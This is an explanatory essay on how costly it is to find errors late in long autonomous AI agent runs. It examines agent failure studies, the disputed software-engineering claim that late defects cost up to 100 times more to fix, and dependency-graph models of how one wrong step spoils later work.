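# The cost of finding errors late in long autonomous AI runs

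## What it means to find an agent's error late, and what makes up the cost

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a database, that let it act as well as write. A person sets the task, and the agent takes one action at a time, reading each result before choosing the next, sometimes through dozens of unsupervised actions. If it makes a mistake early and carries on, much of the later work may rest on that mistake, and the person may learn of it only when the finished product turns out wrong. Software engineers have an old and disputed rule that a defect can cost up to 100 times more to fix if found late. Whether something similar holds for agents depends first on what counts as late and what counts as cost.

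An *agent run* is one attempt by an agent at a task, from the instruction to the final output, without a person directing each step. A *step* is one turn, in which the agent reasons, takes one action and observes the result. An *error* is a wrong step or belief in a run, and a *failure* is a run that ends without meeting the task's requirements. Errors often do not lead to failure. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 runs of about 35 steps each by command-line coding agents using seven models from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. The *decisive error* in a failed run is the one that, in hindsight, determined the failure, and it need not be the first error.

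It is hard to say how many hours autonomous runs now last. The nearest public measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an agent completes at a given success rate. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that METR's chart put Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview at about 4 hours at 80% success in early 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A shortage of long tasks helps to explain the warning, since METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite took people eight hours or more. METR added far longer tasks in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An agent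 is typically several times faster than a person on tasks it completes, so a 4-hour horizon does not mean that it works alone for 4 hours.

An error spreads through *dependent steps*, the later steps that use the result of an earlier one and are wrong if that result is wrong, so a run's length alone is a poor guide to how far an error can spread. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) builds long test tasks in two ways. One inserts more necessary steps into an existing chain, such as two or three extra filtering operations in a database task. The other joins several separate tasks into one workflow. A mistake at the start of a chain can spoil everything after it, while a mistake in one of several separate tasks mostly affects only that task (though a robot stacking one set of blocks may still knock over another). METR makes a similar distinction: it does not count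 a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a thousand-hour task.

### When an error counts as late

*Discovery delay* is the number of steps, or the time, between an error and the moment someone or something notices it. If an agent makes an error at step 58 and notices it at step 60, the delay is only two steps, even though the error was found late in the run. An error made at step 2 and noticed at step 30 has a delay of 28 steps, during which it can spread. Counting from the start of the run would wrongly give the first error the longer delay.

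A run can also become unrecoverable well before anyone notices a problem. Zhao and colleagues marked three moments in each of 1,184 failed runs: the decisive error, the step after which they saw no correct recovery, and the first outward sign of trouble, if there was one. In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without any message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had settled into the wrong directory, where it went on to write every page of the site. The first outward sign of trouble came at step 23, when the command that should have recorded the files returned a message that the directory was not a repository. By then the error was 21 steps old, and in the annotators' judgment the run had been unrecoverable for 17 steps.

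Zhao and colleagues call an error unrecoverable if they did not observe the agent recovering from it. A person who looked in at step 10 could have told the agent where it was. Even at step 23, moving the finished pages into the right directory might have rescued most of the work. An agent working without help can therefore fail to recover from an error that is still fairly easy to fix.

The moments do not always come in that order. Signs typically appeared around ten steps after the decisive error, but a sign can also appear while the run is still recoverable. Discovery delay lasts until somebody notices the error, so a misread sign does not end it. Another agent in the same data had to create a shared directory in a system folder. It tried to use sudo, a utility that grants administrator rights, but the system could not find sudo, which meant only that the program was missing. The agent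 concluded that it lacked permission, built the directory under its own home folder, and finished by checking the access rules on that copy, which were in order. The evidence against its conclusion had been on the screen since the first step. Discovery delay can also end before any sign appears, if a reviewer reads through the steps and spots the mistake.

### Five parts of the cost

The cost of an error has five parts: finding its source, discarding and redoing dependent steps, repairing what remains, dealing with outside effects, and human time. *Cost escalation* is the claim that an error costs more to fix the longer it goes undiscovered. This may be true of only some of the parts.

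Finding the source of an error means working back from the symptom to the step that caused it. A long delay leaves more steps to search, and the symptom may look nothing like its cause. A wrong guess can waste many steps. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and this behaviour accounted for 39% of all the steps that agents took after their runs could no longer be saved. Delay doesn't always make the search harder, though, and in the website run the problem was explicit in the message at step 23.

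*Rework* is the work that an agent must discard and do again. It grows with the number of steps already taken that depend on the error, and that number can be much smaller than the delay. Each extra step of delay adds at most one dependent step, so rework grows at most in proportion to the delay, unless a step takes more work to redo than it took the first time. Only the second pass counts as extra, because a run without the error would also have done those steps once.

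Repair means making the corrected part fit with the work the agent keeps. It may take more effort the later the error is found, since there is more finished work to check and adjust. If the agent throws everything away and starts again, there is nothing to repair, but it has to redo all the work.

An *outside effect* is a change the run makes to a system, record or person beyond its own workspace. When an error has an outside effect, the cost of finding it late tends to jump, and depends more on whether someone finds it before a particular event than on how long the delay lasts. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that moves a database and deletes the backup before it has finished transferring the data. If someone notices while the original data are still intact, they can make a new backup. If the transfer has already gone wrong, the data may be gone, and another day of delay adds little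 to the loss. Errors that nobody ever finds also belong in this category, because people act on the wrong result even though nobody spends time fixing them.

Human time covers reading the agent's work, deciding what to do about it and correcting it by hand. Part of this time is fixed, because a person must first learn what the run was about, whether the error is two steps old or fifty. The rest can grow with the amount of finished work to inspect. At OpenAI, apparently complete assignments can contain mistakes that need substantial human correction, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The agent's own steps also cost money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts the median researcher's use of agents in October 2026 at $2,400 a day at list prices, so a firm can reasonably add up the five parts in money.

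### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an agent to analyze its net sales, and the analysis takes 60 steps. The data has separate columns for gross and net sales, and at step 6 the agent mistakenly picks the gross column. Of the remaining 54 steps, 30 use that column, starting with steps 7 and 8, and the other 24 cover unrelated topics such as delivery times. Nothing leaves the agent's workspace until the run ends. These figures are made up.

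If someone notices the error at step 8, the agent needs one step to find the source and three to redo steps 6, 7 and 8. If someone notices it only at step 60, because the totals disagree with the company's accounts, the agent needs perhaps six steps to trace the discrepancy, 31 to redo the faulty step and the 30 steps that depend on it, and three to fit the new tables in with the pages that were already correct.

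Now suppose the mistake at step 6 was a misspelt word in a chart heading, which no later step uses. Finding it takes one step and correcting it takes another, whether that happens at step 8 or step 60.

| Part of the cost | Wrong column, found at step 8 | Wrong column, found at step 60 | Typing mistake, found at step 8 | Typing mistake, found at step 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the source | 1 step | 6 steps | 1 step | 1 step |
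| Redoing the faulty step and its dependents | 3 steps | 31 steps | 1 step | 1 step |
| Repairing what remains | 0 | 3 steps | 0 | 0 |
| Outside effects | none | none | none | none |
| Human time | 5 minutes | 30 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Total | 4 steps, 5 minutes | 40 steps, 30 minutes | 2 steps, 2 minutes | 2 steps, 2 minutes |

The wrong column takes ten times as many steps to correct when it is found late, while the typing mistake takes the same number either way. Both errors have the same discovery delays, 2 steps in the early case and 54 in the late one. The difference comes from the number of later steps that depend on the error, and the position of those steps also matters. If all 30 dependent steps came straight after the error, in steps 7 to 36, rework would stop growing at step 36. If they all came in steps 31 to 60, discovery at step 30 would require hardly more rework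 than discovery at step 8.

The tenfold ratio is fragile for two further reasons. First, it assumes that redoing a step takes as much work as doing it the first time, but an agent that has written its analysis as a program may be able to change one column name and rerun the whole thing. If that takes two steps instead of 31, the late total falls from 40 steps to 11. Second, the ratio is very sensitive to the size of the early fix. If the early fix had taken two steps instead of four, the same late fix would have taken twenty times as many steps as the early one. A large ratio can therefore result from a very small early fix, even when the late fix is not unusually large.

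A limit on the run can turn an error that takes many steps to fix into a failure. METR, for example, caps the time and the tokens (the units of text that a model processes) for its test runs. The whole analysis takes 64 steps if the agent finds the error early and 100 if it finds it late. Under a limit of 80 steps, the run with the late discovery fails, even though the agent has worked out exactly what went wrong and how to fix it.

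### Three separate questions

There is a simple argument that longer runs must fail more often. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a fatal error, a run of *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 55% for 60. Wang and colleagues describe this compounding fall in success as chains of dependent steps get longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also found that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded alone on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight.

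The simple argument leaves out recovery, and longer tasks may also be harder. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, in which the link between run length and failure reversed once they controlled for task difficulty. The kind of work also matters a great deal. Naam compares METR's figure of 4 hours at 80% success with about 16 minutes for real tasks inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for unclear tasks and faulty tools.

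We can't tell from failure rates whether an error takes more work to fix when it is found later. Suppose every error took five steps to fix, whenever it was found. A run of 600 steps would contain about ten times as many errors as a run of 60 and might well fail more often, even though no single error took more work to fix. To test whether delay adds work, we have to compare the same error found after different delays, as in the table above.

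Finding an error earlier usually requires a *human check*, a planned point at which a person inspects the work before the run goes on. The check takes time in every run, including the runs with nothing wrong, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often it catches an error. In the invented example, catching the wrong column at step 8 saves 36 steps and 25 minutes. If a five-minute check catches such an error in one run out of 20, it saves an average of 1.8 steps and 1.25 minutes per run, and is probably a waste of time. If it catches one in every five runs, it saves as many minutes as it takes, plus about seven steps per run.

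## The claim that late software defects cost up to 100 times more to fix

Software engineers have argued about the cost of late discovery since the 1970s. A *defect* is a fault in a program or in the documents behind it, such as a misunderstood requirement, a poor design or a coding mistake. A traditional project goes through phases: requirements, design, coding, testing, delivery and maintenance. According to the claim, a defect from an early phase costs more to fix in each later phase, and up to 100 times more after delivery. Delay here means the number of phases between making a defect and fixing it, so a month's delay on a short project can count as longer than a year's delay on a long one.

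### Where the figure of 100 came from

In 1976 and 1977, IBM, the telephone company GTE, the defence contractor TRW, and Bell Labs, which worked on the Safeguard missile defence system, reported on large projects. According to O'Reilly's *How Much Architecting Is Enough?*, part of a later book chapter by the software engineer Barry Boehm, the reports showed rather consistently that a change after delivery cost about 100 times as much as a change during the requirements phase. Boehm, who had written the TRW report, put these results and a few others on a single chart in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. The chart, now known as Boehm's curve, plots the relative cost of a fix against the phase in which it happens. It has a steep line for large projects and a flatter line, rising about 5 to 1, for small ones.

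The usual explanation is that a lot of later work depends on early decisions. Correcting one sentence in the requirements may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of test cases and many pages of the manual. In the terms used for agent runs, the incorrect sentence has many dependent steps.

It is hard to check how well the 1970s reports support the number. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues went back to them in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016) before testing the claim on new data. The reports did not include the individual data points. In the GTE and TRW reports, it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money, and across the sources for the chart it can mean calendar time, effort or price. These measures can differ greatly. If a fix takes an engineer one hour but waits three weeks for the next release, counting calendar time will give a far larger ratio than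 counting hours of work.

Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that fixing a problem after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than fixing it during requirements and design. They added "often" because the ratio was more like 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems, and because even in large, critical systems a good architecture could reduce it significantly by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules. Their example of a large system with such an architecture was the million-line CCPDS-R. Menzies and colleagues describe a study of what appears to be the same system, in which design changes took about twice the effort of changes to code and tests, and the cost of a fix rose only slowly through the coding and testing phases.

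By 2001, the best-known advocate of the curve no longer presented 100 to 1 as a general law, but many people still teach something close to a general law. The Project Management Institute's *Cost of Change on Software Teams* teaches that the average cost of fixing a defect rises exponentially with the time it takes to find it. It adds that Boehm found the same for agile teams, which work in short cycles and release often. *Upstream Decisions, Downstream Costs* repeats a higher range, 50 to 200 times, from a paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

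### Bossavit's case against the evidence

The most persistent critic of these numbers is Laurent Bossavit, a former software developer who wrote *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*, a book about claims in the field that people repeat without checking. He investigated a set of ratios in Roger Pressman's popular textbook *Software Engineering: A Practitioner's Approach*. According to Pressman, an error that costs 1 unit to correct during design costs 6.5 units just before testing, 15 during testing and 60 to 100 after release. Pressman cited 1981 course notes by the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute".

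In online notes titled *Rubric*, Bossavit describes his search for the research behind the ratios. The institute was a training programme in Los Angeles, which had changed its name by 1982. He found no one there who claimed to have done the research. He thinks Pressman probably took an IBM course where an instructor presented figures from elsewhere. If any project data ever existed, they date from 1981 at the latest, and perhaps from as early as 1967.

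Another note in *Rubric* traces how the citation changed as other writers copied it. A 2003 article replaced "course notes" with "monograph", which suggests a work of scholarship. A 2006 web article left out Pressman and stated that the institute "has reported" the figures. It also garbled them, stating that an error found after release cost up to 100 times more than one found in the maintenance phase, although maintenance happens after release. Bossavit searched for that wording and found it on about 130 web pages and in nine scholarly articles. Hillel Wayne, in his newsletter Computer Things, concludes that the IBM study does not exist.

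Pressman's ratios therefore provide no evidence for the claim. Bossavit calls Boehm's work more credibly sourced, but some of Boehm's sources are weak too. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper, the IBM report in the list above, studies code inspections, in which colleagues read through a program together to look for mistakes. *An apology to readers of Test-Driven iOS Development* points out that Fagan mentions a factor of 10 to 100 only as an anecdote about the old way of working. He measured the time that projects saved by introducing inspections. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* summarizes Bossavit's wider complaint that Boehm misrepresented the few studies he cited, including one with a ratio of 2 to 1 in the opposite direction.

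Later writers have also misattributed figures. One set puts the cost of fixing an average defect at $139 in the requirements phase, $455 in design, $977 in coding, $7,136 in testing and $14,102 in maintenance, or roughly 1:3:7:50:100. A third note in *Rubric* reports that several books and articles attribute these ratios to Boehm and Basili's 2001 list. The list contains no such figures. Because of errors like this, ten citations for the claim may trace back to one source or none, though that doesn't show the claim is false.

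### The replies, and other evidence for a rising cost

Bossavit's book drew several replies in 2018 on a mailing list for engineers of safety-critical systems. Olwen Morgan (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, objected that "not true" differs from "not proven", and that properly controlled trials of such claims are difficult and expensive. Les Chambers (2018) added in the same thread that engineers can reasonably let an effect inform their decisions even if nobody can measure it reliably. Both points are fair, but neither gives a reason to believe that late defects cost 100 times more to fix rather than 5 times more.

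The fullest reply came from the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (2018, also in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*), who agreed that nobody had proved the claim but tried to explain why it might hold anyway. He supposes that one change to the requirements causes X changes to the design, each of which causes Y changes to the code, each of which causes Z changes to the tests. Nobody knows X, Y or Z, so as a first approximation he treats them as equal. He recalls that Boehm, after a careful look at a limited set of cases, put the number at 4.6. Over three steps, that multiplies to about 97, close to the claimed 100.

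The result is very sensitive to the factor chosen for each step. A factor of 2 gives 8, and a factor of 10, which Ladkin says others have proposed, gives 1,000. The argument also assumes that people make each of these changes separately. If the architecture confines a change to one module, as Boehm and Basili recommend, X and Y may be close to 1. Ladkin defends the estimate only as a rough number that is better than none when somebody has to bid for a contract.

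Other evidence of escalation comes mostly from large engineering projects. *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates costs for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft, a military aircraft or a small communications satellite. It estimates that a requirements error that costs 1 unit to fix in the requirements phase costs 3 to 8 units in design, 7 to 16 while the system is being built, 21 to 78 in integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation.

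These ranges come from three methods: adding up costs from the bottom, breaking down a project's total cost, and working through a hypothetical project from the top. The top of the range for operations is more than 50 times the bottom. Part of the escalation presumably comes from the hardware, since changing a part that a factory has already made costs more than editing a file. Menzies and colleagues count the study among those with real project data, from five NASA projects, but they sharply criticize the earlier work it cites in support. Of the nine sets of ratios in the study's table of previous work, only Boehm's came from measurements on real projects, and four were fictitious examples.

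Menzies and colleagues found nine sources of real project data, the four from the 1970s and five later ones. In 1995, the telecommunications company Nortel reported that patching software in customers' hands cost exponentially more than fixing it in system testing. A 2007 report also found an exponential rise in cost at 19 organizations with the highest rating for process maturity, though apparently by asking people rather than by measuring. At workshops on defects, participants from Toshiba and IBM put the cost ratio for large projects at 137 to 1 and 117 to 1, but didn't supply the data.

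Other reports suggest a smaller increase. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain noncritical defects took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late. Tables from Hughes Aircraft, covering more than 66,000 defects, suggest that the cost of a fix does not necessarily rise exponentially and does not always rise from one phase to the next. The raw data behind these reports are no longer available either, so nobody can work out why the results differ, but the high ratios tend to come from large systems and from defects that had reached the customer.

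### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues had much better records. The 171 projects they studied ran between 2006 and 2014, mostly in the United States and Mexico, and produced banking systems, web applications, medical devices and engineering design tools, among other things. The typical project was small. At the median, a team of six worked for 61 days and wrote or changed about 4,200 lines of code.

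Every team used the Team Software Process (TSP), developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where two of the paper's four authors worked. Developers on a TSP team plan their tasks in detail and log their time. They check their own work against a list of the mistakes they tend to make before colleagues inspect it. A trained coach helps the team and checks its records.

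For each defect, a developer recorded the phase in which someone had introduced it and the phase in which someone removed it. Delay was the gap between the two. Developers timed their work as they did it, usually with a stopwatch tool, and subtracted interruptions. When three people spent half an hour in a meeting, it counted as 90 minutes. Developers also estimated how long each defect took to find and fix, but Menzies and colleagues chose not to use those estimates, because they left out much of the time spent in meetings and running tests. Instead they used

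$$\text{time to fix a defect} = \frac{\text{total time spent on the task}}{\text{number of defects found in the task}}$$

where a task might be one inspection meeting or one round of tests. The total includes noticing the problem, preparing the fix and checking it.

They then sorted the defects by phase of origin and tested whether those removed later took longer to fix. They used the Scott-Knott method, which splits the removal phases into the two groups whose average times differ most. It keeps the split only if the difference is statistically significant at 99% confidence and a randomly chosen fix from one group has at least a 60% chance of taking longer than one from the other, where 50% would mean no difference. If it keeps the split, it looks for further splits within each group. They left out any combination of origin and removal phases with fewer than 30 defects.

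The median times, in minutes, were as follows. *Unit tests* check one piece of a program, *integration tests* check that the pieces work together, *system tests* check the whole, and *acceptance tests* involve the users. "Before development" is the period when managers settle the project's goals and scope.

| Where the defect arose | First review or inspection listed | Code inspection | Unit test | Integration test | System test | Acceptance test |
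|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 11 | – |
| Planning | 8 | – | 24 | – | – | – |
| Requirements | 13 | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 | – |
| Design | 11 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 14 |
| Code | 10 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

These fix times rose far less than a hundredfold. A requirements defect took a median of 13 minutes to fix in the first review, so a hundredfold rise would mean about 22 hours. In system testing, the median was 24 minutes, and nine tenths of fixes took 126 minutes or less. Only the difference for planning defects passed both statistical tests. They took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

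A smaller rise is harder to exclude. Requirements defects took about two and a half times as long to fix in integration testing as in the first review, and Menzies and colleagues treat the difference as possible noise because it failed their tests. But the times varied so widely that a test could easily miss a real doubling. For requirements defects found in system testing, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 108 minutes, more than four times the median. They were also looking for a strong effect, and defined "very much" harder as taking longer to fix in a late phase than in all earlier phases combined. For a requirements defect in integration testing, that would have meant more than 67 minutes. A rise from 10 minutes to 20 over five phases would never meet the definition, though a manager might well care about it.

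Menzies and colleagues offer five hypotheses, still to be tested, for the flat result. The effect may be a relic of the punch-card era, when programmers could not work interactively. It may occur only sometimes, since they found nearly as many papers against it as for it. It may be confined to very large systems. Modern methods, which encourage teams to revise older parts of a system, may have reduced it, and so may modern tools, which make large reorganizations easier. Their data cannot show which of these is right, because when they divided the projects into more uniform groups, the largest group had only 17 projects.

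Project size deserves more attention than the other explanations, because Boehm had already drawn a flatter line for small projects. The median project here has 4,200 lines of code, so most of them belong on that line, where the expected ratio is about 5 to 1 by the time the customer has the product. Ratios between 1 and 3 before delivery are strong evidence against a universal law of 100 to 1, but much weaker evidence against what Boehm and Basili wrote in 2001.

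The use of TSP is another reason for caution. Menzies and colleagues argue that TSP is mainly a better way of monitoring a project and would be unlikely to eliminate a widespread problem, but they don't claim that their results hold outside it. Highly structured methods like this can change repair times a great deal. Boehm and Basili report that when NASA used Cleanroom, another such method, only 5% of fixes took more than an hour, compared with more than 60% under the standard process. The TSP teams removed 44% of the defects before coding began. Teams that choose such a method may also already be more careful than most.

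The data stop at delivery, where the largest ratios are supposed to appear. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older charts rise steeply well before then, one of them 40-fold by acceptance testing and another 100-fold before delivery. The 100-fold figure is doubtful as a comparison, because Boehm and Basili use it for problems fixed after delivery, but the 40-fold rise is enough to support their argument. The data can't rule out a sudden jump at release, such as the one reported at Nortel.

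The paper also has no measure of how serious each defect was, and a few of its numbers are inconsistent. For example, it reports dropping projects with fewer than 30 defects, yet its summary of the remaining projects shows that at least a quarter had 28 or fewer. This inconsistency doesn't explain why the paper found no steep curve, since no ratio in its main results is higher than 3.

Greg Wilson had taught Boehm's curve for more than twenty years when he reviewed the study. In his review, also titled *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Wilson, 2021), he accepted that the steep rise was not there but wondered how widely the finding applied. He then found that all four undergraduate software engineering textbooks he still owned taught the exponential increase. When Menzies and colleagues asked a small sample of professional engineers about 11 common rules about software, the engineers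 agreed most with the rule that requirements errors cost least to fix early in development and most in production.

### How a cost curve can mislead

These studies all compared defects that people happened to find early with different defects found late. None left the same defect in place for different lengths of time. Differences between the two groups of defects could therefore make a curve rise even if delay has no effect, or keep it flat even if delay matters.

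Hard defects may take longer to find. Suppose a project has 80 easy defects that take one hour each to fix and 20 hard ones that take ten hours each, and that delay doesn't change these times. Reviewers catch 70 of the easy defects and five of the hard ones, and testers find the rest. The average fix then takes 1.6 hours in review and 6.4 hours in testing. A chart of these averages would show a fourfold rise, although no defect became harder to fix. Something like this probably happens, since reviews, analysis tools and tests catch different classes of defect, as Boehm and Basili note. Timing faults between processes that run at the same time, for instance, often show up only when the program runs.

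The bias can also go in the other direction. *An Empirical Study of Dormant Bugs* examined 20 open-source Apache systems, where 33% of the bugs introduced in one version went unreported until a later version. Developers took a median of five days to fix these dormant bugs and eight days to fix the others. The developers who fixed the dormant bugs were more experienced, which may explain the difference. Calendar days are also a poor measure of hours worked, so the result doesn't show that bugs become easier to fix with age.

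Another possibility is that a late phase adds a fixed amount of work to every fix. Say that checking a correction takes 15 minutes in a code review but four hours in system testing, because testers have to repeat a whole set of tests by hand. A correction that takes five minutes to write then takes 20 minutes in review and just over four hours in system testing, about 12 times as long. A firm can avoid the extra work by finding the defect before system testing starts. Once that phase has started, the extra work is the same for a defect that someone introduced that morning as for one that is a year old, so leaving a defect for another month within the phase adds nothing.

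Comparing defects within the same testing phase gives a rough check on whether age matters, and the table of median times shows no steady increase with age. In system testing, defects from before development took 11 minutes and the much younger coding defects took 13. In integration testing they took 15 and 14 minutes. Requirements defects took longer in both phases, at 24 and 33 minutes, but only 10 minutes in unit testing. However, defects from different phases are different kinds of mistake, and the statistical tests did not cover these comparisons.

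A related distortion comes from dividing the total effort of a phase by the number of defects found in it. If testing takes 40 hours and finds 40 defects, each appears to take an hour. If better reviews leave only four defects to find, each appears to take ten hours, even though the product has improved and testing took no longer. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge that their formula has this weakness. Since it would tend to inflate the effort attributed to late defects, it makes their finding of no increase somewhat more convincing.

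The same formula can also hide a defect that took a long time to fix. If a round of testing finds one requirements defect that takes 110 minutes to fix and nine coding slips that take ten minutes each, the total is 200 minutes, so the formula assigns 20 minutes to every defect. That is less than a fifth of the time the requirements defect took and twice the time each slip took. How much this averaging reduced the differences in the results depends on how often defects with very different fix times turned up in the same task.

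Medians also hide rare defects that take very long to fix. Boehm and Basili estimate that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of the defects, so a defect in that 20% causes on average 16 times as much rework as one of the rest. If 95 of 100 late defects take ten minutes each to fix and the other five take 100 hours each, the median and the 90th percentile are both ten minutes, but the mean is more than five hours. Menzies and colleagues argue that such outliers, if common, would have appeared in the upper percentiles. That is true, but even rare outliers can account for most of the total repair time. The mean includes them, so it is the figure that matters to a firm deciding how much to spend on early checks.

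### Which of the conditions agent runs share

On the large projects of the 1970s, a late fix often involved several groups. One might write the requirements, another the code, and a third might run the tests, so correcting an early mistake meant explaining it to people who had never seen it and reopening work that others considered finished. Within a single agent run, there may be no handoffs. The same agent interprets the instruction, does the work and tests it, often within hours, and the log records what it did at each step. The main handoff comes at the end, when the agent gives the result to a person who has not followed the run, much like an engineer who inherits somebody else's code.

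A released product is expensive to fix because customers already have it. During most of a run, nobody else depends on the agent's work, so a mistake in a draft or a test copy of a program has effectively not been released. That changes when the agent sends an email, alters a live database or publishes code. A software team usually knows its release date, but an agent may do any of these things at step 12 of a long run without anyone having planned it.

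Manual retesting matters less when an agent writes software with automated tests, because the agent can rerun them after every correction. If AI also makes work easy to redo, as argued above, this suggests that these runs resemble the small, interactive projects on the flatter line more than Safeguard. Other kinds of work, such as a market analysis or a legal memo, have no such tests. If an agent corrects an early assumption in one of these documents, a person may have to reread all of it to check whether the conclusions still follow.

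Agent runs may be worse off than the 171 projects in one respect. Developers on those projects reviewed their own work and had colleagues inspect it, often before anyone built on it. Boehm and Basili estimate that peer reviews typically catch around 60% of defects. An agent working alone, like GPT-5 in the website run, may have no independent check between its first assumption and its final output. The flat curve from TSP projects is therefore weak evidence about the cost of a mistake that nobody had a chance to catch earlier.

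Ladkin's multiplying changes can occur wherever later work uses an earlier result, even without handoffs, customers or manual tests. This is as possible in one agent's 60-step run as in a team's three-year engineering project. Agent runs are also much easier to experiment on than projects like a missile defence system, which nobody could ask a team to build ten times with the same mistake in it. A researcher can copy a run at step 6, plant the same error in every copy, and point it out to the agent after two steps in one copy and after fifty in another.

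## How one wrong step affects the steps that depend on it

The simple argument that longer runs must fail more often gives a run of *n* steps a *pⁿ* chance of success, where *p* is the chance of getting any one step right. At 99% per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest run an agent can complete at a given success rate *s*:

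$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and can't be corrected, an agent that is 99% accurate at each step has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.5% accuracy, the figure rises to 138 steps, so halving the error rate doubles the length of run the agent can manage. The computer scientist Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". The arithmetic is a reason for pessimism about long runs, but it also suggests that small gains in accuracy can make much longer runs possible.

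The formula does not account for the errors that agents repair unaided or for the work needed to fix an error. It counts a run as failed from its first error, whether fixing that error means redoing one step or 99.

### Counting the steps that depend on an error

We can draw a run as a *dependency graph*, with one point for each step and an arrow from each step to every later step that uses its result. An error in one step spoils every step we can reach by following the arrows from it. If someone finds the error at step *t*, the rework is the faulty step plus every spoiled step up to *t*.

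Suppose a run has 63 steps. They might form a chain, in which each step uses the result of the one before it, as when an agent cleans a dataset, filters it and then reshapes it. They might form a splitting tree, in which one step feeds two others, which feed 4, then 8, 16 and 32. An early decision about which customers count as active could feed a set of analyses in this way. In a merging tree, the agent might read 32 documents, combine them into 16 summaries, and continue combining until it reaches one conclusion. The steps might also form nine separate subtasks of seven steps each, such as nine unrelated bug fixes, or all be independent of each other.

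The table gives the rework in steps, assuming that the agent finishes one level of a tree before starting the next and does the subtasks one at a time.

| Arrangement of 63 steps | Error at step 1, found 10 steps later | Error at step 1, found at the end | Average for an error at any step, found at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 11 | 63 | 32 |
| Splitting tree | 11 | 63 | 5.1 |
| Merging tree | 1 | 6 | 5.1 |
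| Nine separate chains of seven | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Unrelated steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If each step has a 1% chance of going wrong by itself, 47% of runs contain at least one error, whether the steps form a chain or are unrelated. When nobody finds errors until the end, the average run needs about 17 steps of rework in the chain and 0.6 with unrelated steps. The *pⁿ* model gives the same chance of an error-free run in both cases, so it doesn't capture this difference in rework.

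The effect of delay also depends on how the steps are arranged. In the chain, an error made at step 1 takes almost six times as much rework if it is found at the end rather than ten steps after it was made. In the nine separate subtasks, the rework is the same either way, because the error affects no steps after step 7.

The average number of steps an error can spoil is the same in both trees, because reversing all the arrows leaves the number of connected pairs unchanged. The worst case is much larger in the splitting tree, where an error in the first step can spoil the whole run. In the merging tree, a misread document spoils at most six steps, counting the reading itself.

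In practice, the person fixing the error has to work out the dependency graph from the agent's log. The log lists steps in order, and some dependencies leave no trace in it. For example, an agent that wrongly treats a file as having passed its tests may skip a later test, and no command in the log will refer back to the mistake. A person who can't tell which steps are safe must either inspect them one by one or redo everything after the error. Redoing everything takes as much work as it would in a chain, even if most of the steps were fine.

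### Wrong results that later steps reuse

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that builds an intermediate database table early in a run and forgets to exclude deleted records. All the later analyses read from that table, so their results are all inflated. Comparing the results won't expose the mistake because they all share it. Wang and colleagues add that agents in long workflows increasingly make local patches instead of rechecking their assumptions. In this example, if an agent corrects ten totals but not the table, the eleventh total will still be wrong.

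One study of 3,132 agent runs doesn't establish how often one wrong step affects later ones. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 performed the runs on four kinds of work: browsing websites, running operating-system commands, querying databases and controlling simulated robot arms. They succeeded in 36.3% of the runs. Another language model sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories, one of which, "history error accumulation", covers early mistakes that persist and distort later work. This category accounted for 0.1% of the failures on operating-system tasks, which is one or two runs, and none of the failures on the other tasks.

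That would mean wrong results are almost never reused, but the category probably misses most cases. Wang and colleagues' rule for labelling their example runs favours the nearest cause at the point where the run went wrong. If the judging model applied the same rule, it would count a bad plan that spoiled thirty later steps as a planning error. Planning errors made up 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. Wang and colleagues argue that such errors often arise early and spread, but they don't report how many steps each one spoiled. The judging model agreed well with a human annotator, but the comparison covered only 40 failed runs, and a sample that small may not have included any cases from such a rare category.

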